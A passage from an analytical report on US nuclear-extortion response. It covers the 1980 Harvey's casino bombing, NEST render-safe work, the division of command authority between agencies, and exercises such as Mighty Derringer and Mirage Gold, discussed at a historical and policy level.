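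The responders had to compare that chance with their chance of disabling the bomb themselves. Repairs and security improvements later cost about $18 million. Let *p* be the chance that the extortionist's instructions would arrive, be true and work, and *s* the chance that the responders' own method would work. If they had to choose one or the other, paying $3 million made sense only if

(*p* − *s*) × $18 million > $3 million,

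so *p* had to exceed *s* by more than one-sixth. The sum leaves out the lives of the people carrying the bomb and the encouragement to imitators, both of which count against paying. Nobody had a good estimate of *s*, but the agents evidently thought *p* was very low.

The FBI pretended to pay, hoping to delay the explosion and catch the extortionists, according to Tahoe Quarterly's *The Man Behind the Bomb*. Shortly after midnight, an FBI pilot took off with $1,000 in cash, bags of cut newsprint and an armed agent hidden behind the seats. The extortionist was waiting in a mountain clearing with his younger son, planning to seize the helicopter at gunpoint, but they never met. Tahoe Quarterly says the extortionist's ineptitude was probably to blame, and he had forgotten the battery for his signal light and had to buy another. But in Higginbotham's account, the pilot also followed a winding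 highway instead of flying in a straight line as instructed, and searched the wrong area for over an hour.

On Wednesday morning a caller told the sheriff's office to flip a particular switch and await further instructions. Danny Danihel, who led the county fire department's bomb squad, built a rig to flip it from a distance. The explosives experts advised him not to use it, because the switches had been widely reported in the news and hoaxers were calling constantly. The call did come from the extortionist, but the switch did nothing and he only wanted more time. Even if he had been offering real help, the responders had no way to tell him from a hoaxer.

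### The decision to use a shaped charge

By then experts had arrived from the Army, the Navy, the Livermore laboratory and NEST. At a meeting on Wednesday morning they considered encasing the bomb in concrete or carrying it to a golf course. Leonard Wolfson, a civilian consultant to the Navy, proposed a shaped charge, an explosive that cuts in a chosen direction. He hoped it would separate the bomb's firing system from the dynamite before the dynamite could go off. At noon the group voted unanimously to try it.

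Scientists at Livermore helped with the calculations over a computer link, and a contractor in Las Vegas made the metal parts, which came by helicopter. Danihel, who had been awake for 30 hours, placed the charge. He fired it from the street at 3:46 p.m., about 34 hours after the supervisor found the box. The shock set off one of the booby traps, and nearly 1,000 pounds of dynamite blew a five-storey hole in the hotel. Reed records that nobody was hurt.

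Five minutes later, the extortionist's side telephoned to offer another exchange, apparently unaware of the explosion. According to Higginbotham, the timer still had at least three days to run. Had the responders known this, they could have waited, arranged a second ransom drop and perhaps arrested someone, but the deadline in the letter had passed. Their decision to try disabling the bomb was reasonable for an empty building, since a failed attempt would do much the same damage as letting the timer run out. It would have been far harder to justify for a nuclear bomb in a city, where a failed attempt might kill everyone who had not yet left.

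An arrest also might not have helped much. The extortionist's sons later described a design that left no safe way back into the box once he had armed it, which supports the claim in the letter. At his trial, however, the extortionist told an FBI bomb analyst that there had been a simple way to make the bomb safe. He was defending himself and suggesting that Danihel had blown up the hotel on purpose, so he had a motive to invent one. Many years later, Jonkey told Higginbotham that he still would not know how to defuse the bomb.

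### How the FBI caught John Birges

In Jonkey's experience, casino extortionists always had to come for the money, and agents caught them when they did. This time the drop had failed, so the FBI had to rely on small pieces of evidence. A motel manager remembered two men with a white van. They had registered under a false name, but the clerk had written down the van's number plate. The van belonged to a young roofer named John Birges, who said he had left it in the mountains while looking for a place to grow marijuana. The agents did not believe him but could not disprove his story.

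Investigators put five innocent engineers under surveillance and went through more than 123,000 records. By November they still did not know where the dynamite came from, although a local newspaper had reported the theft of $50,000 worth from a construction site in June. Investigators checking for stolen plutonium would have far fewer places to ask than those tracing dynamite.

In June 1981, when the reward had reached $500,000, a man told the FBI that a woman he had dated had described the plot to him before it happened. She was also a former girlfriend of the young roofer. Agents found a speeding ticket showing that the roofer had been on a road down from the mountains, with two passengers, on the morning after the failed drop. Faced with a perjury charge, he confessed, and so did his brother. On 15 August the FBI arrested their father, also named John Birges, a Hungarian immigrant who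 claimed to have lost $750,000 gambling at Harvey's.

Gross's refusal to pay had not deterred the father, who had already stolen more dynamite and begun planning a second bomb, for which he meant to demand $5 million. His convictions included conspiracy and carrying explosives between states, according to federal judge Alarcon's judgment on his appeal. A Nevada court later sentenced him to life in prison, where he died in 1996.

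### How responders approach an unknown device

Reed writes that the FBI and bomb squads had been unprepared for the Harvey's bomb, and that NEST's job afterwards grew to include sophisticated conventional bombs. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, NEST's leaders also realised that a home-made nuclear device might have similar defences, and that their tools could not have dealt with it. They acquired better equipment for seeing inside a device and disabling it precisely.

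NNSA's *Operations*, an archived web page, defines the render-safe mission as gaining access to a device that might produce a nuclear explosion, diagnosing it and disabling it. The teams combine scientists and technicians from the weapons laboratories with military bomb-disposal specialists.

Responders first try to see inside the device without disturbing it. The value of this became clear three weeks after Harvey's, when a Titan missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw a nine-megaton warhead into a ditch. A military disposal team had put a chain around the warhead and was ready to pull it out, but scientists from the Energy Department's Accident Response Group insisted on X-raying it first, over the objections of the team's commander. The X-ray showed that it was safe to move. Those scientists knew how the warhead should look inside, but a team facing an improvised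 nuclear device would have no drawings to compare with its images.

The team also looks for anti-tamper features, which NEST calls "penalties" because they punish a wrong move by setting off the device. Jack Doyle, an early technical director of NEST, assumed that anyone clever enough to build a nuclear bomb would be clever enough to protect it. It is hard to know whether the team has found every penalty. The X-rays at Harvey's revealed features that were not in the letter, and could have missed others.

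Meanwhile, weapon designers at the laboratories study the images and advise from a distance. In the 1970s, field teams sent drawings by attaching a slow fax machine to a telephone, sometimes a pay phone, and an office in Maryland relayed them to the laboratories. Teams now send images immediately over classified links. They can consult a much wider range of experts than could fit on an aircraft, but the people at the scene still have to describe accurately what they see.

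The advisers then recommend a method, from defusing the device to blowing it apart. Before the team acts, it may surround the device with a tent or cone full of foam. The foam could catch radioactive debris if the device's conventional explosives went off, but would be useless against a nuclear explosion. Reed dates the first use of such a tent to an exercise in 1984.

### Getting specialists to the device in time

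Officials also faced a problem they called "time-distance". The best-qualified people lived near a few laboratories and bases, but a device could be anywhere. Chris Ronay, a bomb analyst at the FBI's explosives centre in Washington, did not reach Harvey's until Wednesday afternoon, after the experts had voted. He was standing in the street when the charge went off.

Suppose a device will go off in *T* hours, and specialists need *F* hours to arrive and *D* hours to study and disable it. They succeed only if *F* + *D* is less than *T*. If *F* is 10, *D* is 20 and *T* is 24, they are six hours short. The government has tried to close such gaps both by making *T* longer and by making *F* shorter.

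It considered keeping one team on each coast, but in 2005 it chose to place equipment and people in several cities and rely on a new technology called stabilisation. A stabilisation tool delays a device from working until the specialists arrive, so in the example it would have to hold for more than six hours. The local stabilisation teams also received better diagnostic equipment, so the laboratories could start studying the device while the specialists were still travelling. The risk is that a less experienced crew has to approach a booby-trapped device first, before anyone fully understands it.

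By 2018 officials were confident enough in newer tools to let the regional FBI teams disable a device themselves. NEST trains and equips these teams under a programme called Capability Forward, and laboratory scientists advise them as they work. The teams were in more than a dozen cities by 2023. In the example, a team that arrives in one hour would have up to 23 hours to do the work. This seems a sensible trade, since FBI bomb technicians deal with booby traps more often than weapon designers do. But the local team depends heavily on the communications link, because its members probably know less about nuclear weapons than their advisers.

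Demand for this help appears to have grown. CBRNE Central, a trade news site, reports that NNSA's 2019 budget request included equipment and training, provided jointly with the FBI, to meet increased demand for stabilisation. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an order approved in August, requires standard training for partner agencies and proficiency tests that the department has validated. It also makes a senior official responsible for helping to develop and validate tools for dealing with a device.

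### What has had a real test

No government is publicly known to have found or disabled an improvised nuclear device. NEST, the FBI and the military practise on mock devices, often with foreign teams, but the people who build them have to guess what a real extortionist would do.

Responders have used parts of the procedure in real incidents. The X-ray at Damascus worked on a weapon whose design was known, and Russian or Chechen specialists defused the radioactive bomb near Argun. At Harvey's, the responders had remote expert advice and a full evacuation, but their X-rays could not penetrate the lower part of the box, and the bomb exploded. The tools have improved much since 1980, but there is no public record of anyone using the stabilisation tools, the foam containment or the Capability Forward teams against a real nuclear device.

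## Who commands the response in the United States

The explosives experts at Harvey's voted before they fired the shaped charge. If the device were nuclear, the Attorney General would make that decision, acting through the director of the FBI. NEST's weapons scientists, who would probably understand the device best, would only advise. A mayor or governor would normally decide whether to evacuate the city, but might know less about the threat than the Attorney General or NEST.

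This arrangement grew out of a criminal statute, agreements between departments, and a series of presidential directives, some of them still secret.

### How the FBI and the State Department got the lead

Reed traces the FBI's lead in domestic cases to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but the Act's wording is narrower. The text on govinfo, the government's publications site, requires the bureau to investigate "all alleged or suspected criminal violations" of the atomic energy laws. It also lets the president use any government agency to safeguard nuclear material. Neither provision puts the FBI in command of another department's scientists. The duty to investigate also predates the 1954 Act, since the National Archives' *Classification 117* dates the bureau's category for such cases to 1946, the year of the first Atomic Energy Act.

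Still, a duty to investigate covers much of an extortion case, because the threat is itself a crime. FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) notes that the sender breaks federal law whether or not he has any radioactive material. (FEMA is the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security.) The FBI can therefore investigate as soon as the letter arrives, before anyone knows whether there is a bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission already took the FBI's role for granted in 1974, when General Graves told his Nevada manager to support the senior FBI agent at the scene.

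The FBI has no such authority abroad, where the 1982 memorandum on "malevolent nuclear incidents" gave the State Department the lead. Richelson dates the memorandum to 28 January in one place and June in another. Giving a diplomatic agency the lead makes sense because NEST can work abroad only if the host government requests or accepts its help. Officials probably expected this arrangement before the memorandum, since the State Department had led a 1980 exercise in New Mexico, which the players treated as foreign soil.

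The Energy Department's Order 5530.2, of September 1991, dealt with NEST itself. According to Richelson's summary, it covered how the department would learn that the team was needed, how the team would mobilise, operate and stand down, and what the department would tell the public. It also divided responsibility for NEST among Energy officials, including the manager in Nevada, but the team still worked for whichever agency led the response. NNSA officials writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 called NEST "fundamentally an advisory organ".

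### From two kinds of management to one

These documents included little about protecting the public if the FBI failed. Officials came to use "crisis management" for the FBI's work of trying to find the culprits and prevent the attack. "Consequence management" meant protecting and treating people, both before and after an explosion or release.

Presidential Decision Directive 39, which President Clinton signed in June 1995, kept the FBI as the lead agency for crisis management at home and made FEMA the lead agency for consequence management. Under the plans that followed, the FBI also had the overall lead until the Attorney General transferred it to FEMA. The directive came two months after the Oklahoma City bombing, in which crisis and consequence management had begun at the same time.

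During a nuclear extortion threat, the FBI's work and FEMA's can overlap. Hospitals may need to prepare and a governor may need to move people while the FBI is still looking for the device, so FEMA cannot wait for the FBI to finish. Dividing responsibility between the two agencies still has some appeal, since detectives know little about running shelters.

To improve coordination, Clinton's Directive 62 of May 1998 created a national coordinator for counter-terrorism on the National Security Council staff. The coordinator oversaw policy and advised on budgets but did not command the FBI or FEMA during an incident, and both agencies kept their separate roles.

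In February 2003, President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5, which told the government to treat crisis and consequence management as a single function. It made the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents. The Secretary coordinates federal resources if another federal agency asks for help, if overwhelmed state or local authorities ask for it, if more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved, or if the president orders it. A credible nuclear threat would meet the third condition almost at once, because the FBI would need the Energy Department's help.

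The 2003 directive also left the Attorney General in charge of investigating terrorism. In practice, the government still has two lines of authority, although it now tends to avoid describing them that way. Each has its own plan. The law enforcement annex reproduced by EPA (2018) guides federal, state, local and tribal agencies on investigating terrorist threats, while FEMA's annex deals mainly with response and recovery.

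### What the current documents settle

Federal plans for managing the consequences of a nuclear incident have changed repeatedly. The Federal Register (1996) announced a radiological emergency plan that set out each federal agency's role in a peacetime emergency. A broader national plan replaced it in 2004, but in 2023 FEMA still had to tell planners to stop citing it. FEMA's 2023 annex replaced a 2009 plan for improvised nuclear devices and a 2016 annex.

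In the annex's table of lead agencies, the Defense Department leads for weapons in its custody, the Energy Department for its own facilities, the NRC for the plants it licenses, and Homeland Security and FEMA for all intentional incidents. These categories overlap, so if an extortionist stole material from a licensed plant and threatened a city with it, the NRC, FEMA and the FBI could all reasonably claim to lead part of the response. FEMA accepts that an incident may have more than one lead agency and expects them to settle matters through national coordinating bodies.

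The government treats any possible terrorist incident as an actual one until the Attorney General, through the FBI director, decides otherwise. This rule favours the FBI while the facts are uncertain and avoids an argument over jurisdiction in the first hours. But it also means an ordinary accident with radioactive material could be handled as a crime scene at first.

The most recent presidential documents are hard to check. The one that matters most for command, a 2021 memorandum called NSPM-36, is classified. FEMA lists it as the guidelines for how agencies respond together to terrorist threats. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 19 followed in March 2023. The White House's *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023) says the memorandum aims to protect the country from terrorism with such weapons and keep non-state actors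 from obtaining them. According to Leone, in *Biden signs classified memo with new guidelines for radioactive, nuclear-material nonproliferation*, it set the first comprehensive policy for securing radioactive materials and prioritized permanently disposing of the most worrying weapons-usable material.

These published aims cover prevention and would do little to help an official find out who commands a search. The memorandum itself is classified and may contain more. A president can also replace a classified directive without announcing it, so any public account of the chain of command may be out of date.

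### Why investigators and mayors want different things

State and local governments are mainly responsible for deciding whether people should shelter or leave. The FBI has most of the information they need, but it also has good reasons not to share it widely. News of an investigation could lead the extortionist to flee, destroy evidence or set off the device early. It could also expose an informant. FEMA warns that even positioning emergency supplies in advance can compromise an operation.

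If the deadline is *T* hours away and warning and evacuating people takes *W* hours, the mayor must know about the threat by hour *T* − *W* to get everyone out in time. With a 24-hour deadline and a 14-hour evacuation, the FBI can keep the threat to itself for only ten hours before there is too little time for a full evacuation. Investigators may still be unsure by then whether the threat is real.

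A mayor who is told early still faces a hard decision. In the earlier example of a letter backed by quite strong evidence, the chance of a real device was only about 5 per cent. A mayor who evacuated for every such letter would order about 19 needless evacuations for each real bomb, and people would probably stop obeying well before the nineteenth. FEMA also expects frightened people to leave areas that are in no danger, blocking roads that responders need. If a bomb exploded during an evacuation, many people could be caught in cars, which offer little protection from fallout.

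The investigators' case for secrecy is stronger than it may look to a worried mayor, but it applies only to public announcements, and the FBI can still tell the mayor privately. Evacuation planners need to know roughly where the device might be, when it might go off and what it might do, which the FBI can usually tell them without naming its source or its suspects. With a few hours' private notice, a city can call in staff, check its shelters and draft a warning without committing to an evacuation.

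FEMA's annex reflects this reasoning only in part. Under the annex, the FBI should pass information about credible threats to the agencies that handle consequences, but in "rare instances" investigators may limit what they release for security reasons. The annex gives mayors no clear way to challenge such a decision. The habit of keeping cities out of decisions dates back at least to 1994, when a large exercise left out state and local police altogether.

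The two sides also compete for the same people. NEST scientists help search for a device and, after an explosion, would help measure the contamination. An attack might be the first of several, so the FBI could want them to search for a second bomb while a governor wanted them to map the fallout from the first. The Energy Department expects NEST to struggle after a few days to a week of intense work unless other agencies send similar specialists.

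### A credible threat from the first call

Suppose a mayor receives a letter that demands money within 48 hours and claims a nuclear bomb is hidden in the city. The police call the nearest FBI field office. Each office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, who handles such reports and is the local contact for police, firefighters and health officials. Each commercial nuclear power plant also has its own FBI liaison agent.

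The coordinator passes the threat to FBI headquarters, which starts a Threat Credibility Evaluation. The participants discuss whether the threat is credible, whether it could cause substantial deaths or damage, and what help the field office needs. Specialists from the laboratories contribute their credibility assessment. The evaluation also starts the first operations. If the participants reject the threat, the FBI can still pursue its author for the hoax.

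If the threat looks credible, the FBI activates a crisis team from several agencies at its headquarters, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group. Within the group, FEMA runs a unit that advises on sheltering and evacuation, identifies who is at risk and suggests how to prepare responders. This unit is the main practical attempt to join crisis management with consequence management, since it places FEMA staff alongside the investigators.

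In the city, an FBI On-Scene Commander sets up a Joint Operations Center, which has a consequence management group that can include state and local officials. A place in that group is probably the mayor's best chance of learning what the FBI knows. The FBI can also ask for a Domestic Emergency Support Team, made up of experts from several agencies. The head of FEMA helps get approval to send the team, but the FBI chooses its members and controls it once it arrives.

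The Energy Department also sends its radiological and technical teams. The published documents are clearer about whom the teams support than who signs the order to send them. In 1974 General Graves kept the decision to send teams for himself and the head of his operations centre.

Once someone finds a suspected device, responders assume that it is real, that its owner intends to defend and use it, and that it will work unless an authorised team stops it. These assumptions are sensible for people about to approach a bomb, but they are a poor way to judge a threatening letter because they would justify treating almost every letter as an emergency.

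The Attorney General, acting through the FBI director, has primary responsibility for locating the device and rendering it safe. FBI bomb technicians do the work, with advice from the laboratories. Classified directives presumably settle how far down the chain of command that authority can be delegated, and whether the White House must approve a particular method. With an hour left on a timer, a technician may need permission quickly, but a president would have good reason to want a say in an action that could destroy part of a city.

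For an American weapon in military custody, however, the Defense Department can declare a National Defense Area, which temporarily puts private land around the weapon under military control. The senior officer at the scene sets the boundary, with the landowner's consent if possible. The Energy Department has a similar power for weapons and material in its own custody.

Agencies have to coordinate anything they release publicly about a suspected attack with the White House, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. Homeland Security maintains a communications strategy for such incidents, and the White House communications office reviews its content. The worst delay is more likely to come from officials in Washington arguing over what to reveal than from the technology, because FEMA's alert system can reach every mobile phone in an area.

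The president can put an agency in charge of coordinating the response, or tell the Secretary of Homeland Security to take over. The president can also declare an emergency, which releases federal money and help. A governor usually has to ask for this first, but the president can act alone if the incident is mainly a federal responsibility. A political demand would also go to the White House, because neither the FBI nor a mayor can change national policy or release federal prisoners.

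FEMA's annex mentions that agencies may receive requests to move people and equipment into place because of an imminent terrorist threat, but leaves the subject to other documents. The companion plan for preventing attacks is not public, although state and local officials can request a copy. A mayor who had read only the public plan would therefore know much more about cleaning up after a bomb than about what to do before it went off, even though a nuclear extortion case may consist entirely of the hours between the letter and the deadline.

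### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The agencies in this chain have lost staff and been reorganized since FEMA published its annex. In February 2025 the NNSA dismissed about 300 employees, by most press counts, and took nearly all of them back within days. The Energy Department's count of the dismissals was much lower. During the government shutdown that October, the NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400 at work.

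These events probably harmed NEST less than one might expect from the numbers, because most of its scientists work for the contractors that run the laboratories and were not among the federal employees who went home. But federal officials direct the team and deal with the FBI, so losing them during a threat would slow decisions even if every physicist were available.

Money seems to have been less of a problem. The administration asked for about $30 billion for the NNSA in 2026, around a quarter more than the year before, most of it for nuclear weapons. NEST's share is tiny, at $260 million in 2023. That was about 30 times its 1986 budget, not adjusted for inflation, but by 2023 NEST had also absorbed the Energy Department's teams for weapon accidents and reactor emergencies.

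The closure of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office has already put part of the annex out of date. FEMA had described the office as the department's focal point, with a 24-hour watch desk in the national operations centre. A city official following the 2023 text could now waste time looking for the right person. FEMA also lost nearly a tenth of its workforce in the first five months of 2025, leaving fewer people to staff both the advisory unit at FBI headquarters and the response to any disaster already under way.

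The FBI kept its formal role but moved many of its people to other work. Nearly a quarter of its agents were working on immigration enforcement, according to figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025. The moves may not have affected the weapons coordinators or bomb technicians. But most extortion cases have depended on ordinary detective work, such as checking thousands of records after the Harvey's bombing, and the bureau would have to pull agents back quickly to do it.

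### How Britain and Canada divide the job

Britain gives the police a larger part in both kinds of work. A senior police officer usually chairs the local group that coordinates the response to a terrorist incident. The fire, ambulance and health services and the local council are also members. The Home Office leads for central government, and ministers meet in the Cabinet Office briefing rooms, known as COBR. Under official guidance, the police are also normally the ones to recommend an evacuation, but they can force people to leave only in limited circumstances, such as when people are inside a cordon after a terrorist incident.

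A British police commander is therefore less likely than an American mayor to have to decide on an evacuation without the investigators' information. But the same police service has to weigh public safety against its own investigation, and no elected mayor has an independent duty to press for a warning.

Canada's system is closer to the American one. Under the Security Offences Act, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police has primary responsibility for investigating crimes that threaten national security. Health Canada leads the Federal Nuclear Emergency Plan, which coordinates federal help with the radiological effects. The provinces are responsible for protecting their residents, so a Canadian premier could face much the same problem as an American governor if the federal government holds the secret information.

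## Exercises that rehearse the response, from 1977 to the present

As far as anyone knows, no American official has ever had to command the response to a real nuclear device in a city, so most of the evidence about how that response would go comes from exercises. The most ambitious are full-field exercises, in which agencies send people and equipment to a real place to find and disable a mock device. Actors or colleagues play the terrorists, and controllers give participants information as the scenario develops. Command-post exercises are cheaper because controllers simulate most of the fieldwork, while commanders and their staffs still make the decisions. In a table-top exercise, officials only talk the problem through.

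A full-field exercise is a good way to check practical matters, such as whether the vans, detectors and power drills all reach the same city. Controllers can hide a real radioactive source for the searchers to detect. But the exercise is a poor test of how people behave when they might die, and it cannot show what a real extortionist would do.

There have also been too few exercises to measure NEST's reliability. Reed counts about 30 exercises and deployments between 1975 and 1994, of which perhaps a dozen were real deployments. If NEST found the device in three exercises out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent by the 95 per cent test that set the upper limit for threat letters. A failure can be more informative, since one missing set of equipment is enough to reveal a flaw in the plan.

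### The early exercises

The first major exercise, NEST77, took place at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. Livermore designed and built a sophisticated mock device, and the players had to work out how it was built and disable it. Livermore's atmospheric centre also predicted where the fallout would have gone if the device had exploded. In a 1980 exercise in New Mexico, the players pretended to be on foreign soil, and in 1984 they practised a discreet search of a major city.

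A 1988 exercise in California began when attackers raided a convoy, stole an American weapon and took hostages. The players searched for the weapon, negotiated over the hostages and practised making the weapon safe. The technical problem was probably easier than in Idaho, because the government has drawings of its own weapons, but the hostages made the FBI's job harder.

### Mighty Derringer, 1986

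Mighty Derringer is the best-documented exercise because the government has released dozens of internal papers about it. The National Security Archive's *The MIGHTY DERRINGER Nuclear Exercise of 1986* (2012) describes these papers as the first detailed public look at how the responding agencies worked. According to Borg's *Exercise MIGHTY DERRINGER* (1986), the National Security Council sponsored the exercise and planned it for 3 to 12 December in Nevada, Indianapolis and Washington.

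*Trip Report, December 7 to 13, Camp Atterbury, (Indianapolis), Indiana* (Smale, 1987) describes a scenario in which terrorists had stolen two nuclear devices from a developing country and hidden one abroad and the other in the United States. *Twenty square blocks of downtown Indianapolis are destroyed in the Mighty Derringer* (Unredacted, 2012) adds that a man named "Gooch" led the group, and describes the devices as improvised.

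Part of the Nevada Test Site stood in for Montrev, a fictional Spanish-speaking country. An assault force captured the first device there, and specialists disabled it. The setting was not foreign to NEST's commander, who normally ran the test site and so already knew exactly what local help he could get.

In Indianapolis, a few teams searched downtown with hand-held and van-mounted detectors for a real radioactive source that represented the second device. They traced it to a house where the terrorists were holding hostages. The exercise then moved to Camp Atterbury, a military base outside the city, where the FBI's Hostage Rescue Team negotiated with the terrorists and then stormed the building.

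William Chambers, presumably the physicist who had led the team sent to search Boston in 1974, was the controller for the Indianapolis phase. He writes in *"Quick Look" Report, Mighty Derringer CONUS* (1986) that the players gained control of the device and completed a simulated disablement sooner than scripted. The controllers then started the next phase on schedule, as if the disablement had never happened.

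In the scenario, the device exploded at about 7 a.m. on 11 December. FEMA's *Report on Montrev/Indianapolis Terrorist Situation (No. 3)* (1986) put the yield at one kiloton and reported total devastation over 20 square blocks. The simulated governor asked the president to declare a major disaster, and the vice president set off to inspect the damage. Smale's team gave the players results from milk and water samples and fallout readings based partly on a real nuclear test. This phase lasted about 29 hours.

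Overriding the players' success was reasonable, because the people who had come to practise consequence management would otherwise have had nothing to do. But it makes the headline result of the exercise meaningless. Indianapolis was destroyed in the exercise because the timetable called for it, and the players' earlier success with the device was also simulated.

### What the players reported afterwards

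The participants' criticisms are more useful than the outcome. In *Comments on Mighty Derringer*, Henry (1987) circulated a report by Ray Duncan, who thought the exercise was realistic and the command structure much better than in earlier exercises. Fred Jessen, the founder of the credibility programme, was much harsher. In *Mighty Derringer Critique* (Jessen, 1986), he complained that the scenario was badly planned and that agencies stopped playing too early. Even he agreed that the new command structure had worked far better than most people expected, and that the assessment and intelligence staffs had worked together for the first time.

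Both men found that secure communications were poor. Duncan wrote that the players in Indianapolis had serious trouble exchanging classified information with Washington, the Nevada site and their home laboratories. Jessen pointed out that an Energy Department communications centre in Maryland had closed at the end of the working day, which stopped part of the classified traffic.

The choice of how to disable the second device depended on whether it was identical to the first. Chambers thought the players were unsure which features had to match and how to check them. Jessen partly blamed the rush to finish in Montrev, which had prevented a proper examination of the first device. In a real case, a team could have repeated the method that worked on the first device when the second had a different booby trap.

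It was also unclear who controlled the area around the device after the assault. Duncan found general agreement that only one person could be in charge there, but the Energy and Defense Departments had no joint policy on who that should be. Senior officials settled the question on the spot at both sites. Duncan did not want to rely on that in a real emergency, so he recommended a written policy.

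NEST also had too little equipment and too few people for two sites. It had only one full set of diagnostic equipment, so a truck or aircraft accident could have left it unable to examine an improvised device properly. Duncan recommended buying a second set, storing it in a different building and never carrying both in the same vehicle. After the simulated explosion, officials quickly began planning to send the search teams home, although the city urgently needed people who could measure radiation. Duncan suggested training the searchers to take those measurements as well.

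The exercise probably made working with local government look too easy, since a real mayor with 20 ruined blocks would be much more demanding than the participants were. Duncan saw no major disputes with the state and local agencies that took part, but he thought this might be because their representatives had not pressed hard for information and help.

Jessen's most relevant criticism for extortion cases is that the Los Alamos assessors, when judging credibility, treated the players' intelligence reports of an early-stage plot as a conventional threat message with demands. The methods the laboratories had developed for letters did not automatically work for other kinds of warning.

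### Mirage Gold, New Orleans, 1994

Mirage Gold, held in October 1994, was the last in a series of exercises called Mile Shakedown. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports more than 800 participants, and Reed about 850. They came from NEST, the FBI, the military, FEMA and other federal agencies. In the scenario, a fictional American extremist group called the Patriots of National Unity had hidden nuclear devices in and around New Orleans.

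The players raided safe houses, questioned informants and studied captured documents. Scientists walked through the French Quarter with detectors in their briefcases, while other players searched the streets in rented vans and aircraft with cameras flew overhead. After a raid gave the FBI a lead, a mobile NEST unit detected a mock device in a shed at an airstrip. The specialists put a foam-filled cone around it and disabled it. The players also used FBI information to find and disarm a second device aboard a vessel on a nearby lake.

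In Time's slightly different account, the searchers took three days to find a simulated weapon on a naval base. The airstrip may have belonged to the base, which would explain the difference in location.

On paper, the players found and disabled both devices. But in one serious mistake, nobody recognised that drawings in a safe house showed the firing system of one of the bombs. The drawings could have been critical in deciding how to disable that bomb. The mistake is worrying because the people best able to read such drawings worked for the laboratories that took part, but the responders did not use that expertise.

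The planners also left out state and local police, a step backwards from Indianapolis, where police had at least taken part. New Orleans police would have known the city better than visiting scientists, and in a real emergency they would have closed roads and answered calls from frightened residents. Leaving them out made the exercise easier to run and keep quiet, but it removed one of the hardest parts of the response.

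### Admiral Beers's charge

The official after-action report on Mirage Gold was favourable, according to Richelson. But Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official directly responsible for NEST, wrote in a memorandum of 25 January 1995 that the organisers had run the exercise to "stack the deck" and achieve "unrealistic success". He said they had positioned NEST's people and equipment beforehand and leaked information about the mock bomb, including its location and the type of radioactive source inside it. He also questioned the credibility of NEST's leaders.

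If Beers was right about the leak, finding the device is almost no evidence of NEST's ability to search. Suppose a well-prepared team would find a hidden device 90 per cent of the time and a badly prepared team 30 per cent. A success in a fair exercise then triples the odds that the team is well prepared. If somebody has told the searchers where to look, either team will succeed nearly every time, so a success barely changes the odds.

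An exercise that starts with the team already in place cannot test whether the team would have arrived in time and with its equipment, even though a disorganised deployment after the Boston threat led to NEST's creation.

However, organisers can have an honest reason for putting people in place before an exercise starts. After Mighty Derringer, Jessen asked planners to reconsider whether to act out the whole deployment, because people who were still travelling missed much of the exercise. An organiser with 800 people and a few days might sensibly skip that step. This would be misleading only if the result were presented as evidence that they could have arrived in time.

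There is no similar excuse for leaking the location, except perhaps to keep a stalled exercise moving. The organisers may also have felt some pressure to succeed, because a public failure would have been awkward to explain after a large budget increase. Time reported that the Energy Department had almost doubled its budget for nuclear emergencies over four years, to $70 million, while its overall funding fell by more than 9 per cent.

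Beers's charge deserves considerable weight because he was responsible for the programme he was criticising. The favourable report could still have been sincere, since participants may well have learned a great deal and worked well together in an exercise that was worthless as a test of the search. The failures are the most trustworthy evidence from New Orleans, because organisers who wanted an impressive success had no reason to arrange for everyone to miss the drawings.

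### The Sewell review and what changed

Beers asked for a full review of NEST. Duane Sewell, the former Livermore official who had sent a man to the Palomares accident in 1966, chaired the review, and his team reported on 12 July 1995. Sewell knew the work well, but he was not a complete outsider, because Livermore was one of the laboratories that supplied NEST's volunteers.

Richelson lists a dozen subjects the report covered, including command, training, field exercises, logistics, intelligence and funding, but does not give its conclusions. The range suggests that the team responded to Beers's complaint by examining the whole organisation. It is hard to tell which later changes came from Sewell's recommendations and which from the wider quarrel between agencies that followed the exercise.

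Reed says the government reorganised NEST into three parts. Advisory teams would leave early from Washington to help local officials and gather information for the teams that followed. Search teams would look for the radioactive object, and a Joint Technical Operations Team, which included military bomb-disposal specialists, would make it safe. Officials could therefore send part of NEST without waiting for the rest.

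Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who directed the Energy Department's emergency response office, described the new approach to Congress in 1997, in testimony that SourceWatch reproduces. NEST could now send anything from a five-person advisory team to 800 people. It held smaller exercises more often, which she said had improved coordination and simplified command. The Bulletin's article also credits the reforms with better coordination, though its authors and Gordon-Hagerty all had reason to present the programme favourably.

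Smaller exercises seem a sensible response to Beers's criticism. It is easier to surprise 20 people than 800, and repeating an exercise helps separate skill from luck. But small exercises may never reveal the confusion that arises when hundreds of people from different agencies share one command post.

Some large exercises continued. According to *U.S. Nuclear Detection and Counterterrorism, 1998-2009* (Richelson, 2009), Jackal Cave in September 2001 involved more than 500 people, 62 aircraft and 420 tons of cargo. A special operations force was supposed to seize a mock device at a British air base so that NEST could disable it. NEST was still in the Cotswolds for the exercise when hijackers struck New York and Washington on 11 September. The organisers cancelled the rest of the exercise and sent everyone home. Their report recommended giving team leaders secure international mobile phones.

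### From TOPOFF to Cobalt Magnet

A separate series, TOPOFF, short for "top officials", tested whether senior leaders could respond to an attack with unconventional weapons. The first exercise, in May 2000, simulated a chemical attack in New Hampshire and an outbreak of plague in Denver, with a related radiological exercise near Washington. The May 2003 exercise simulated a dirty bomb in Seattle and plague in Chicago. The 2005 exercise simulated attacks with plague and a chemical weapon, and the October 2007 exercise simulated dirty bombs in Guam, Oregon and Arizona.

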